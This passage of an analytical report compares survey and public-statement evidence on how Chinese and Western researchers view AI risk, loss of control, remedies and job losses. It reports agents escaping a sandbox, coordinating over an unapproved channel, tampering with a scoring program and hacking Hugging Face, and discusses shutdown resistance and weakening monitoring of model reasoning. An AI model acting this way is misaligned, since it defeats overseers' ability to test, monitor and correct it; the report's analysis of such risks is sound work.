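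The last answer makes the result hard to interpret. Someone can want a pause and also expect companies to ignore it, but respondents apparently had to choose between the two. The 30% could therefore include many people who would have supported a pause they thought would work.

Nearly half of the respondents who build or study large models opposed a pause, compared with less than a third of all respondents. The centre gives the figure for this group as 45.71%, but in one place it describes that number as the group's share of all opponents. That description doesn't fit its other percentages, which imply that 173 respondents opposed a pause and 70 worked on large models. No whole number out of 173 comes to 45.71%, but 32 out of 70 does.

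The centre also asked whether an "ethics, safety, and governance framework" should be mandatory for every large model used in social services. 91% agreed, including 81% of those who worked on large models and 83% of the 173 respondents who opposed a pause. Opposing a pause therefore didn't usually mean opposing all regulation, though the proposal was easy to support because the question didn't specify what a framework would require or cost.

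Corvino and Li's students were somewhat more opposed to a pause a year later, with 43% against and 35% in favour. In 2023 polls that Corvino and Li cite, between 51% and 61% of American adults supported a pause. Those polls sampled the general public, so they don't show that American students or researchers would have disagreed with the Chinese students.

Corvino and Li's article gives two incompatible figures for the share of students who think the government should regulate AI, 31% in the summary and 85.3% in the main text. The larger figure is almost certainly right, because the main text also gives 6.03% who disagreed and 8.65% who were neutral or unsure, and these add up with 85.3% to about 100%.

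The summary is probably missing the first digits of "85.31". It also seems to be missing the first digits of the share of students who doubted that AI would be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States, which it gives as 7% while the main text gives 60.7%. The summary also swaps the numbers of students from the two universities.

Even the correct figure may overstate support for regulation. Corvino and Li warn that students may have given answers the government would like, particularly on regulation and on cooperation with the United States. The answers were anonymous, but the students had to supply their WeChat IDs to be paid. But 82% of Americans supported regulation in one poll, and they had no such reason to please their government. Support also depends on how specific the proposal is. In another American poll, which described a federal agency modelled on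 the one that approves medicines, only 55% were in favour.

### Researchers compared by where they studied

None of these Chinese surveys asked Western researchers the same questions. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, come closer to a direct comparison. In September and October 2019 they emailed 3,030 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 524 of them (17%) completed at least part of the survey. They also looked up where each person had earned an undergraduate degree.

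Each person saw five issues, chosen at random from thirteen, and rated how important it was for technology companies and governments to manage each one carefully over the next ten years. The scale ran from 0 (not at all important) to 3 (very important). The table gives the average ratings for four of the issues, with the number of answers in brackets.

| Issue | First degree in China | First degree in the US | First degree in Europe |
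|---|---|---|---|
| Reducing risks from US–China competition over AI | 2.26 (17) | 1.90 (39) | 1.59 (42) |
| Preventing surveillance that violates privacy and civil liberties | 2.10 (27) | 2.50 (30) | 2.81 (42) |
| Keeping AI safe, trustworthy and aligned with human values | 2.53 (23) | 2.19 (31) | 2.23 (42) |
| Preventing critical failures of AI systems | 2.58 (22) | 2.57 (43) | 2.50 (41) |

The differences over competition look large, but the groups are small. Zhang and colleagues report that the gap between China and the United States is not statistically significant, meaning that chance could easily have produced it. They don't report tests for the other two gaps, but their standard errors allow a rough check. A gap usually counts as significant if it is at least about twice its standard error. Only the gap between China and Europe meets this threshold, at 3.1 times its standard error.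 The gap between the United States and Europe is 1.8 times its standard error, and the gap between China and the United States is 1.7 times.

Even that result is fragile. It depends on 17 answers from people educated in China, and comparing three groups on thirteen issues will probably produce a few large gaps by chance. A standard correction for these 39 comparisons raises the threshold to about 3.2, and the gap over competition falls just short of it.

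Respondents educated in China also seem to differ on this issue from those educated elsewhere in Asia. The average for all respondents educated in Asia was 1.84, which implies that those from the rest of Asia averaged about 1.6, the same as the Europeans. If the gap is real, it may reflect coming from one of the two competing countries more than any broader Asian outlook. In the whole sample, competition was rated lowest of all the issues by a wide margin, at 1.77. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some respondents took the danger seriously but doubted that companies and governments could reduce it through careful management.

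The difference was stronger for surveillance. The gap between China and Europe is 3.9 times its standard error, which passes even the stricter threshold. A separate question about researchers developing surveillance technology for intelligence agencies showed the same pattern. On a scale from −2 (strongly oppose) to 2 (strongly support), people educated in China averaged 0.21, those educated in the United States −0.34 and those educated in Europe −0.52.

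The question concerned the intelligence agencies of the country where the respondent did research, and few respondents did research in China. Most of those educated in China were therefore probably judging American or other foreign agencies, so their answers are not good evidence of loyalty to Beijing.

The survey found little evidence that Chinese researchers are less concerned about AI safety. Those educated in China gave the highest average rating to keeping AI safe and aligned with human values, though the difference between them and those educated in the United States was just short of statistical significance. The two groups gave almost identical ratings to preventing critical failures. In the whole sample, 68% wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority, and answers did not differ significantly by where people had taken their first degree. People educated in China reported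 knowing less about the field, averaging 1.98 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 2.48 for those educated in the United States.

The groups differed more in their trust in institutions. Zhang and colleagues asked how much people would trust various organisations to shape advanced AI in the public interest, again on a scale from 0 to 3. People educated in China rated the Chinese government 1.30, while those educated in the United States rated it 0.14. Both groups rated the American government about 1. Those educated in the United States trusted Western technology companies far more than Chinese ones (1.16 against 0.46). Those educated in China trusted both kinds of company more than the US-educated group did, but they also rated Western companies higher (1.56 against 1.29).

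Both groups rated a possible international research body similar to CERN, the European physics laboratory, at about 2.1, well above their ratings for either government.

They may also differ over openness. People educated in Asia were more likely than those educated in North America to think that researchers should publish their trained models. But only 18 answers came from people educated in China, and their average was closer to the middle.

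Few of the respondents worked in China, which weakens all these comparisons. Zhang and colleagues put their questions about the American and Chinese militaries only to people who did research in one of those two countries, and ten of the 126 answers came from people working in China. The survey can therefore show what researchers who studied in China think, but many of them have moved abroad, and it shows very little about those who stayed. It is also seven years old, and researchers who thought little about US–China competition in 2019 may well think more about it now.

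### Why experts in the same field disagree

Differences among researchers with similar training can be larger than differences between countries. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with machine learning experience, about 10% of those contacted. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. This standard is demanding but doesn't cover most paid work.

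The answers formed two clusters. People in the first see AI as a controllable tool. They tend to believe that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch off a system that behaves badly, and that others exaggerate the catastrophic risks. People in the second see AI as an uncontrollable agent. They tend to expect advanced systems to develop a drive for self-preservation, and to think that technical researchers should worry about catastrophe.

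The clusters describe tendencies, and many people held a mixture of views. About 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% thought such risks were generally overstated. If everyone answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with both statements. Holding both views is reasonable, since a risk can be overstated and still deserve attention.

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the arguments. In his sample, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence", or had heard only the name. The term refers to the idea that an AI with almost any goal would have reason to stay switched on and gain resources, because both would help it reach the goal. He also asked about "scalable oversight", the study of how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves. Among respondents who knew it well, 15% thought that we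 can always turn off an AI that misbehaves, compared with 41% of the rest.

This correlation may arise because reading about safety makes people worry, or because worried people read more about safety. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship in Cambridge, which makes the second explanation quite plausible. The correlations are also modest. Familiarity with instrumental convergence accounts for only about 5% of the variation in whether people thought catastrophic risks were overstated.

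Field tested this explanation more directly in a small experiment. He asked people the same questions before and after they read one of four short texts, chosen at random. Three texts warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. Opinions barely changed, whichever text people read. If ignorance of the arguments were the main cause of scepticism, the warnings should have had more effect. However, a few minutes' reading is a weak substitute for knowing a field, and only 87 people completed the experiment.

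In the 2019 survey, researchers educated in China knew less about AI safety than those educated in the United States, but they rated safety and alignment at least as highly. Field didn't break down his results by country, so his survey can't show whether his two clusters exist in China or in what proportions. Asking his questions in both countries would be more informative than another poll on whether AI is "dangerous", because the answers could show whether people there disagree about how AI will behave or only about how much to worry.

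### What researchers told interviewers

For their study of automated AI research, Field and colleagues invited 182 people and interviewed the 25 who agreed, for 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven worked at leading AI companies and four had left one. Nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and non-profit organisations.

Twenty of the 25 participants named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Many thought it would make every other risk arrive sooner, before governments and other institutions could adapt. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. Participants disagreed about whether governments should set "red lines" that AI developers must not cross, but almost all supported rules that would make developers' work more transparent.

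The main divide was between companies and universities. Researchers at the leading companies said their managers encouraged them to discuss recursive self-improvement, and most saw a fairly clear path to automating AI research. Academics more often expected serious obstacles. One doctoral student said an academic who raised the subject risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

People at the companies said they had watched AI overcome one supposed limit after another. Sceptics replied that the companies have to impress investors, and several participants pointed out that people who already believe in rapid progress are more likely to join such companies. These are all plausible explanations for the disagreement, but they don't show which side is right.

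One of the academics, a professor at a Chinese university, described widespread scepticism in China. When the professor wrote about an intelligence explosion on the social media platform Weibo, readers thought it impossible or years away. The professor said Chinese AI companies were "very application oriented" and simply wanted to make money.

The professor did not seem to share this scepticism. The same participant predicted that companies would try to remove humans from AI research, and worried that researchers would become irrelevant. So this one Chinese academic took the idea seriously, and the scepticism was their impression of what others thought. That impression may have been accurate in the summer of 2025, but it no longer fits companies such as Z.ai, which has since committed much of its new money to a self-training system.

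Several European participants, particularly from Germany and Britain, were similarly sceptical. One doctoral student contrasted their views with Silicon Valley's "completely different mindset". If these accounts are typical, staff at a few American companies are the unusual group, and a survey that compared "China" with "the West" would hide this by averaging their answers with those of Europeans. However, Field and colleagues warn that any international comparison is speculative because their data are limited.

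The study's methods may also have affected its findings. Ten participants came through personal contacts, including contacts from an AI safety training programme, which may have raised the number who saw automated research as a severe risk. The lead researcher worked alone to identify the themes in the transcripts, so nobody checked whether a second reader would have found the same ones. Anthropic's model Claude sorted the participants by opinion for the charts, although some of them worked at Anthropic or its competitors.

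The counts for at least one question don't match. In the summary, 17 of the 25 participants expected companies to increasingly keep their best research models for internal use, but in the main results only half of the 20 who gave a clear answer did. The reasons participants gave are more dependable than the exact counts.

### The missing view from Chinese laboratories

None of these studies separately reports the views of staff at DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot, Alibaba or any other Chinese frontier lab. Field and colleagues counted only five companies as frontier labs, all American-owned. Zhang and colleagues reached people who publish at international conferences, so they may have missed engineers who build products or whose employers keep their work secret.

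The closest substitute is the group of 70 people who worked on large models and answered the Chinese survey about a pause. Some of them may have worked at the leading companies, but the centre didn't separate company engineers from university researchers. They answered in the spring of 2023, before DeepSeek was founded and long before Chinese labs began to talk openly about recursive self-improvement.

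This gap matters because founders and their staff may disagree. Liang says AGI is DeepSeek's goal, but his engineers may have joined for the pay, the technical problems or the chance to publish. Tang warns that self-improving AI will make human oversight harder, but no survey in this report shows whether the people building Z.ai's self-training system agree. We would have the same doubt about OpenAI or Anthropic if we had only their chief executives' essays, but Western lab staff have at least described their views in interviews.

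A useful survey would not have to be very large. If the true gap between Chinese and American researchers over US–China competition is the 0.36 points that Zhang and colleagues found, a survey with about 70 answers from each country would have a four-in-five chance of detecting it. Zhang and colleagues had 17 and 39. It would be harder to persuade employees of Chinese companies that neither their employer nor the government could trace their answers, so the survey could not pay them through WeChat.

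The survey would also have to define AGI in both languages and ask about tasks and occupations separately. It should ask for probabilities, because people who agree that AI poses an existential risk may disagree widely about how likely a catastrophe is. If researchers at DeepSeek and Anthropic gave similar dates for AGI and similar odds of catastrophe, the type of place researchers work would probably explain more of the disagreement about AI than their country of origin.

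## Whether advanced AI could escape human control

Most surveys ask researchers how dangerous AI is without asking how they think the danger would arise. The argument for loss of control has four premises: AI systems become far more capable than people, their goals can differ from human goals, people may be unable to correct them, and the resulting harm could be irreversible. A sceptic needs to reject only one of these premises, so two sceptics may disagree about most of the argument.

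The probabilities of the premises also have to be multiplied together. Someone who gives each premise a 60% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are, should put the chance that all four are true at about 13%. At 90% for each premise, the chance is 66%, and at 30% it is less than 1%. Hinton has estimated a 10–20% chance that AI will wipe out humanity, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. He could therefore have serious doubts about every premise and still be alarmed.

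### Systems far more capable than people

The British mathematician I. J. Good, quoted by CSET, predicted in 1964 that the first machine smarter than a person would set off an intelligence explosion and that "the intelligence of man would be left far behind". Twenty-two researchers argued in September 2026 that automated AI research could cause such an explosion. They include Hinton, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's Jack Clark, and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun. All of them wrote in a personal capacity, as Stan reports in *The window for action may close* (2026).

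GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* summarises their reasoning, which relies on the same loop the American labs describe. Only a few thousand people now work on frontier AI research, and automation could add the equivalent of millions more. The paper suggests this could compress years of progress into months or less. It also cites tentative extrapolations that AI could complete months-long research projects by mid-2028. But *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* (Olson, 2026) reports that the paper considers an explosion far from certain. Chip shortages, slow training runs, tasks that resist automation or diminishing returns could each prevent it.

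In some models of AI progress, growth becomes infinite at a definite date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) finds that this is harder to achieve than recent economic models imply, and that growth can be faster than exponential without ever reaching such a date. If AI's abilities double in 12 months, then in 6, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, all the doublings fit within 24 months. If the doublings instead take 12, 6, 4, 3 months and so on, each is still shorter than the last, but their total has no upper limit. This difference matters less for human control than for the mathematics, because a three-month safety review would take longer than each doubling from the fourth onward in the first case and from the fifth onward in the second.

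LeCun rejects the first premise, at least for today's technology. In a Paris lecture in September, he argued that language models are too limited to endanger humanity, according to Alliancy. Two months later, an Anthropic mathematician claimed to have proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, with Claude's help. Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived, although nobody had yet verified the proof. LeCun replied that this was "a rather strange kind of superintelligence", as quoted in NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026). He said that no car can yet drive itself everywhere, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours.

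That is a good answer to Musk but a weaker one to the 22-author paper, because a system that was superhuman at programming, hacking and persuasion could be very hard to control even if it couldn't park a car.

Huang Tiejun, who chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, has accepted the first premise for more than a decade. According to Logogram, he argued in 2015 that nothing fundamental prevents a machine from surpassing the human brain, and that machines can run without rest, cooperate in any number and improve themselves. In 2024 he predicted that in 20 years AI would be able to do anything people can, orders of magnitude faster. His date is much later than the one in the 22 authors' extrapolations, but he expects the same kind of machine.

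### Goals that differ from ours

*US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) quotes Bengio's explanation of the second premise to a US Senate committee in 2023. An AI may be given a goal that includes or implies keeping itself in operation, which amounts to a survival objective. For example, a system told to keep a website running at all times would have a reason to resist being switched off, which is a case of instrumental convergence. Bengio warned that the consequences could be severe if the system's makers had also specified its goal badly and it was powerful enough to exploit the mistake.

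Developers can't read a model's goals directly from its code. 观察者网's *OpenAI首席科学家拉响警报* (2026) ("OpenAI's chief scientist sounds the alarm") reports that, in a September 2026 essay, Pachocki compared modern AI to something grown rather than designed. Engineers choose the training method and the data, but they can't trace the resulting behaviour line by line.

Such a gap appeared in July 2026, when OpenAI agents that were supposed to be confined to a test environment got out and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Lianhe Zaobao's *AI会否失控毁灭人类？* ("Could AI slip out of control and destroy humanity?") summarises outside investigators' findings. When the agents met difficult problems, they traded information through an unapproved message channel and worked together on ways to deceive or alter the scoring program. This effort led to the attack. The Singapore newspaper compares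 the agents to a student who can't answer the questions and breaks into the exam office.

LeCun sees no reason for alarm in this. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. But Bengio described just such a system, one that pursues the literal goal and ignores what its makers meant. The two men largely agree about what went wrong in July but disagree about whether engineers can keep preventing it as systems improve.

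LeCun also argues that the urge to dominate comes from human evolution, not from intelligence. The French article *Yann LeCun, ex-directeur scientifique de l'IA chez Meta, dit n'avoir aucune crainte* reports his view that AI would have the objectives and guardrails that engineers gave it. This is a strong objection to stories in which a machine comes to hate or envy people, but it doesn't answer Bengio. His website system would have a reason to resist shutdown even without an urge to dominate, because it can't finish its task once it is off.

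Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences accepts the second premise. In a conversation with a *People's Daily* commentator, excerpted in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), he said that a superintelligence's abilities could amplify even a small difference between its goals and human values into a catastrophe. A slightly wrong goal in an office assistant might ruin a spreadsheet, but the same error in a system that runs a country's power grid could leave millions without electricity. In 2023 he warned that a superintelligence might see people as people see ants, which people usually harm without noticing.

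Some Chinese scientists make consciousness part of their argument. Zeng describes superintelligence as a life-like entity that would have its own consciousness. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University warns of "catastrophic consequences" if AI develops "subjective consciousness". Taken literally, these claims make the danger easier to dismiss, because many people doubt that a machine could be conscious. Logogram thinks that by "subjective consciousness" Zhang probably means lasting goals, awareness of its situation and an ability to plan. If so, his view is close to Bengio's. So is the view of Fang Binxing, a cybersecurity scientist in Guangzhou, who wrote in 2020 that AI systems might harm people to defend their "right to survive".

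### Whether people could correct it

LeCun calls the July incident and others like it totally preventable. He says the sandboxes, the closed environments where labs test their agents, were leaky and badly designed, and that many labs don't understand cybersecurity. The 22 authors also want better isolation, and suggest running automated AI research on networks with no outside connection. But a sandbox only works if its builders find the holes before the agent does. LeCun can be confident that they will because he doesn't expect language models to become much better than people, but anyone who accepts the first premise has less reason to be confident.

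The July incident was far from a full loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, defines this as a system being so far outside human control that regaining control would be extremely difficult or impossible. According to Lianhe Zaobao, the report found that existing AI lacked the full set of abilities this would take. A system would have to pursue its aims for a long time, hide what it was doing and keep people from intervening. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did real damage, but OpenAI isolated them. The report predates the attack, so its judgement may need revising, though one intrusion is little reason to reverse it.

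Supervision is also getting harder. Labs watch for trouble partly by reading the notes a model writes while it reasons. Pachocki warns that it is becoming difficult to keep those notes separate from everything else, because newer models reason while they use tools, talk to people and coordinate with thousands of other agents. He concedes that no lab has solved how to monitor and align such systems. Dawn Song, one of the 22 authors and a vice president at Meta, said that people now need AI to monitor the work of AI agents, according to 정 (2026), in *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대* ("The age when AI develops AI"). That would reduce the workload, but people would still have to check whether the monitor could be trusted.

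In a 2022 speech, Zhang Bo said that scientists had expected to lose control only when robots approached human intelligence, but "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary". He was referring to neural networks that their makers can't fully explain or steer, and the harms he had in mind included biased algorithms and fraud using fake videos. This is a much broader sense of "control" than Bengio's. In Zhang's sense, a program that wrongly refuses someone a loan is out of control even though the bank can switch it off.

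One of Zhang's arguments does apply to stronger systems. He thinks intelligence and control are in tension, because a machine can't become intelligent unless people give it some freedom and initiative. If he is right, better engineering can't remove the problem completely. Zhang has a commercial interest in the subject as chief scientist of RealAI, which sells AI security products, but his 2022 speech came before ChatGPT, when worrying about AI was less fashionable.

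Zeng took a more absolute position at the World Peace Forum in Beijing in July 2026. *AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在* (2026) ("The risk that AI replaces people and causes human extinction has always existed") reports him as saying that people will never build an AI that is mathematically safe and so should never use AI to make decisions for them. His conclusion goes further than his premise supports. Nobody can prove mathematically that an airliner is safe either, but people reasonably fly because of airliners' safety record. A better reason for caution is that a superintelligence would have no such record when people first had to decide whether to trust it.

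In the same speech, Zeng said people could lose control of AI without it escaping, by handing over one decision after another to AI agents until they have given up their responsibility. A sandbox would not prevent this, because every step would be legal and probably convenient. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, raised a similar worry in November, writing that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI.

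### Whether the harm would be permanent

Bengio doubts that people will be able to learn from accidents with superhuman AI, as they do with most technologies. He told the senators that "we may only have a few chances" to get its goals right, because waiting for a failure before reacting could be extremely harmful. The 22 authors think that a superintelligence could irreversibly escape human control and marginalize people or, in the extreme case, cause their extinction. Rapid progress would make recovery harder. If an AI made a year's progress in a few weeks, a government that spent those weeks investigating would face a much stronger system by the time it acted.

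A loss of control could be irreversible without causing extinction. Huang distinguishes sudden dangers that alert everyone, such as the first atomic bomb, from gradual ones that are difficult to measure, such as pollution from fertilisers. The slow surrender of decisions to AI that Zeng describes would be the second kind. People could in principle take the decisions back, but a hospital that had let AI run its wards for 20 years might no longer employ anyone who knew how to run them.

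Huang also readily accepts that machines will surpass people, and has questioned whether that would be bad. In 2015 he hoped that a "superbrain" would be less narrow-minded than humanity and that people would overcome their physical limits by merging with it. He admitted that he might be too optimistic and that nobody knew whether angels or devils would arrive. He still calls AGI a future "guardian" of human civilisation, and imagines it expanding into space while people watch over the Earth. His hopes are unusually high for someone who also signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause.

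### Doubters in China

Chinese researchers who consider the danger remote have said much less about it in public than LeCun has. They do seem to exist, since more than a quarter of the senior scientists in Zeng and Sun's survey did not say that strong AI would pose an existential risk, and the Chinese professor interviewed by Field and colleagues described wide scepticism about an intelligence explosion. But neither source names the sceptics or gives their reasons. Scientists who think a danger is remote also have little reason to give speeches about it.

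Song-Chun Zhu comes closest to LeCun's position on capability. If he is right that larger language models can't lead to AGI, they are unlikely to produce a superintelligence soon. But the agents Zhu wants to build instead would generate their own goals, so the second premise would fully apply to them. Zhang Peng of Z.ai expects AI to surpass people in only some respects by 2030, which is a reason to think the danger isn't close but doesn't rule it out later.

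Fang Shimin, a science writer rather than an AI researcher, makes the fullest sceptical case in Chinese. His *人工智能的危险究竟会有多大？* ("How great is the danger of AI, really?", 2026) argues that today's AI has no real intelligence and that anyone who expects a superintelligence to exterminate humanity has consumed too much science fiction. But he thinks that if companies let AI rewrite itself without human involvement, it could evolve as living things do, get out of control, and cause a major disaster. He therefore rejects the first premise but accepts a version of the third, a position that can't be recorded as a yes or no answer about "AI risk".

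### What a collection of quotations can show

Wasil and Durgin collected public statements from China and the United States to see how experts describe extreme risks. For China, they first searched for the Chinese term for AGI, then used the results to find more keywords, including the terms for "existential risk" and "alignment". They prioritized officials and senior people at universities that advise the government. They used English translations where they could, and Durgin translated the rest. Their American search was similar but focused on policymakers and on testimony to official bodies.

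Wasil and Durgin found the same main concerns in China and the United States: AGI, intelligence explosions, and systems that escape human control. Peking University scientists wrote that an intelligence explosion would by default end in catastrophe. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua compared AI to nuclear technology and wondered whether people would have been better off never discovering uranium. Wasil and Durgin also quote a joint statement from a 2024 meeting in Beijing, whose signatories, including Andrew Yao, Zhang Yaqin and Bengio, warned of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes".

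These quotations show that some people in China worry about losing control of AI, but not how many. Wasil and Durgin looked for statements that acknowledged extreme risks and set aside the debate about how likely those risks are. If 10% of experts in one country were worried and 60% in the other, the same search would turn up plenty of alarming quotations in both. Wasil and Durgin describe their method as subjective and attribute concern about existential risk in China to an influential minority of scholars.

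The collection is also small and compares different kinds of people. Of the seven Chinese quotations on safety, three come from one official standard for chatbots. The Peking University passage appears to come from a 2021 paper that Huang co-wrote, so the passage and Huang's speeches probably reflect the same scientist's views. Of the five quotations in the American section, three come from members of Congress, one from Amodei, and one from Bengio, who works in Montreal.

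### Four remedies

Alignment, the effort to give AI the goals its makers intend, is the most direct response to the second premise. Labs now do much of it through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and developers train the model to produce the kind those people prefer. Zeng expects this to fail for superintelligence. He thinks people couldn't understand many of its thoughts, and people can't judge a plan they don't understand.

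Zhou Bowen's colleagues at the Shanghai AI Laboratory have proposed adding to such training in stages. Their "Causal Ladder of Trustworthy AGI" starts with basic training that makes a system approximately aligned. The next level adds tools for examining and changing what the system does. At the highest level, the system reflects on its own actions and refines its understanding of human values. Logogram objects that several levels are research goals rather than working techniques, including mechanistic interpretability, which aims to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. The ladder shows where progress would help, but developing these techniques may take longer than building the system they are supposed to make safe.

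Another response is to limit AI's capability so that the first premise never becomes true. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, wants companies to build narrow tools for particular problems, such as predicting how proteins fold, according to Viet Nam News' *AI tools can bring benefits, but superintelligence poses different risks* (2026). A narrow tool tends to fail within its own task, whereas a general agent with access to email and bank accounts can fail in ways nobody has anticipated. But companies want general agents because one system can do many jobs, which is also why Yampolskiy fears them.

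A less drastic limit would apply only to self-improvement. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025), by researchers in China and the West, builds on a proposed red line under which no AI could improve itself or other AI systems without explicit human approval and help. The paper acknowledges that the criteria for meaningful approval are unclear. An engineer who approves a hundred changes a day without understanding them has very little control over them.

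In February, Zeng argued for putting safety first, even if this makes a model somewhat less capable, and for slowing down rather than risking irreversible harm for quick gains. In the long run, he would like superintelligence to develop its own moral intuition, empathy and altruism, because rules imposed from outside may not hold. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Hinton similarly proposed giving AI something like maternal instincts, since a mother is the clearest example of a more intelligent being that lets a less intelligent one influence her.

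The main appeal of this remedy is that it would still work after people had lost the ability to enforce rules. It is also the hardest to test, because a system that really cared about people and one that had learned to appear caring might behave identically until the difference mattered. An AI with its own morality might also sincerely disagree with ours. Zeng himself asks what would happen if a superintelligence turned out to be "super-malevolent" instead of "super-altruistic". His February hope is in some tension with his July speech, in which he wanted AI to remain a tool and leave every decision to people. The two are consistent if the speech was about current systems and the hope is about a superintelligence that people may be unable to keep as a tool.

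Zhou's main proposal is to develop safety and capability together. Under his "AI-45° Law", safety plotted against capability should rise at 45 degrees, so each gain in capability comes with an equal gain in safety. Logogram notes that METR had published a similar graph shortly before. The law works well as a slogan against neglecting safety, but it is hard to apply as a rule because nobody has a common unit for the two axes, and changing the scale of either one changes the angle. A lab that starts behind on safety and then follows the line exactly will also stay behind by the same amount.

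Huang has made a similar case, saying that nobody should blunt a spear because it is too sharp and that the answer is to build stronger shields. He also wants people to invest as much in dealing with AI's risks as in developing it, though he doubts that they will. The two laboratories' safety records differ more than these statements. Logogram credits Zhou's with one of China's largest and best bodies of safety research, including tests for dangerous abilities, but finds that the academy Huang chairs has produced little such research. Even Zhou's SafeWork-R1, a model meant to have safety built in from the start, went through much the same training as other leading models.

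Neither Zhou nor Huang has said clearly what a lab should do when capability advances faster than safety. A strict reading of Zhou's law would require the lab to hold capability back until safety caught up, which in practice would mean a pause. Huang signed a call for a pause in 2023, and has since said that the right response is to develop defences faster.

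## Jobs, false content, dependence and social order

AI can do harm while under human control. A model that works exactly as its owner intends can still leave a law graduate without a first job or help a thief break into a bank. The owner could switch it off at any time, but may not want to. Researchers in China and the West worry about both these harms and loss of control, but disagree about which should come first.

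### Loss of work

In March 2024 a Chinese non-profit, The Intellectual, brought three experts together in Beijing: Xue Lan, a Tsinghua policy scholar who advises the government; Zhang Hongjiang, the founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence; and Li Hang, the head of research at ByteDance. Bit Wise (2024) translated their discussion in *Where Does China Stand in the AI Wave?*

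Xue said AI would first hit jobs in every field that gathers, processes or passes on information, including media, education, medicine, and secretarial and legal assistant work. Zhang also expected office workers to suffer before manual workers, and thought people of average skill were at greater risk than the best in their field. Li thought AI could basically do any task that people can define clearly and grade.

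Xue added that the speed of change would depend on social institutions as well as on AI, because these institutions strongly protect traditional industries. A hospital may own software that reads scans well and still need a doctor to sign the report. Even someone who correctly forecasts what AI can do may therefore misjudge when people will lose their jobs.

Two years later, Pan Jiaofeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences gave a similar list of jobs at high risk from AI, including programmers, accountants, legal assistants and text editors. *两会2026 ‧ 直击︱AI改变就业体系 中科院专家料会计、法律助律等4职业高危* ("AI changes the employment system: Chinese Academy of Sciences expert sees four occupations at high risk") (杨, 2026) presents this as Pan's forecast, but Pan was citing a Goldman Sachs report, so his agreement with Western forecasts is not independent evidence for them.

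Zhang Dandan, an economist at Peking University, has looked for AI's effects on jobs in data. She told a forum in Shanghai in April 2026 that white-collar work is highly "exposed" to AI, meaning that AI could affect it but won't necessarily. She said companies weren't yet using AI deeply and that she had found almost no effect on people who already had jobs, according to World Journal. In June she told Caixin that AI had hurt hiring. Employment rates hadn't changed, but companies were offering fewer new jobs, especially basic ones for young people.

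A company of 100 people can shrink this way without dismissing anyone. If ten people leave each year and the company replaces only four, six young people a year miss out on a first job without appearing in layoff figures. They also miss the experience that would have qualified them for a better job later.

The Harvard economist Richard Freeman spoke at the same forum. United Daily News reports that he expects comparative advantage to reshape jobs on a large scale, with sharper swings in prices and wages while workers adapt. Comparative advantage means that each worker or machine does what it is *relatively* best at. Suppose AI is 20 times as fast as a lawyer at searching old cases but only twice as fast at negotiating. If computing power is scarce, the AI should search and the lawyer should negotiate, even though the AI is faster at both. Zhang Dandan worries mainly about timing, because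 earlier technologies destroyed jobs slowly enough for new ones to appear, but a company can start using a new model almost at once.

Others in China disagree about how bad this will be. In The Standard's *AI will create new jobs rather than large-scale unemployment* (2026), Jia Jiaya, a computer scientist in Hong Kong who also founded an AI company, expects AI to create many new jobs without mass unemployment, as computers did. Jiang Xiaojuan, an economist and former senior official of the State Council, is less confident because she thinks technology's ability to create more jobs than it destroys has weakened since the 1980s. According to HK01, she gave the example of a city that pays to develop a machine, then pays employers to buy it, although it works much worse than the low-paid workers it replaces. She wants officials to be cautious about AI that replaces people without improving anything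 else.

Her position is close to that of three economists in America, Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson. In the Chinese outlet Yicai, Wang Yan and Wu Yijun of Boston University summarise the economists' view that AI's effect on jobs and incomes depends on which kinds of AI people choose to develop. The economists favour tools that help workers take on harder tasks. Wang and Wu also see a risk to pensions. Employers pay contributions on wages, so if AI raises profits faster than wages, the money for pensions may fall short even while the economy grows.

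### Deepfakes and manipulation

A deepfake is a realistic fake image, video or recording made with AI. In 2022, Zhang Bo of Tsinghua counted fraud using deepfake videos among AI's harms. Deepfake fraud might, for example, lead a pensioner to send money because she heard an imitation of her grandson's voice asking for it.

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues, warns of a related danger, that people who don't care about the truth can use language models to produce large amounts of coherent text on demand. In the introduction to his translation of an essay by Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, David Cowhig describes a political version of this danger, in which networks of automated accounts publish posts that are persuasive, varied and apparently human. Platforms can easily find accounts that all post the same sentence,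 but they have much more trouble finding accounts that make the same point in different words.

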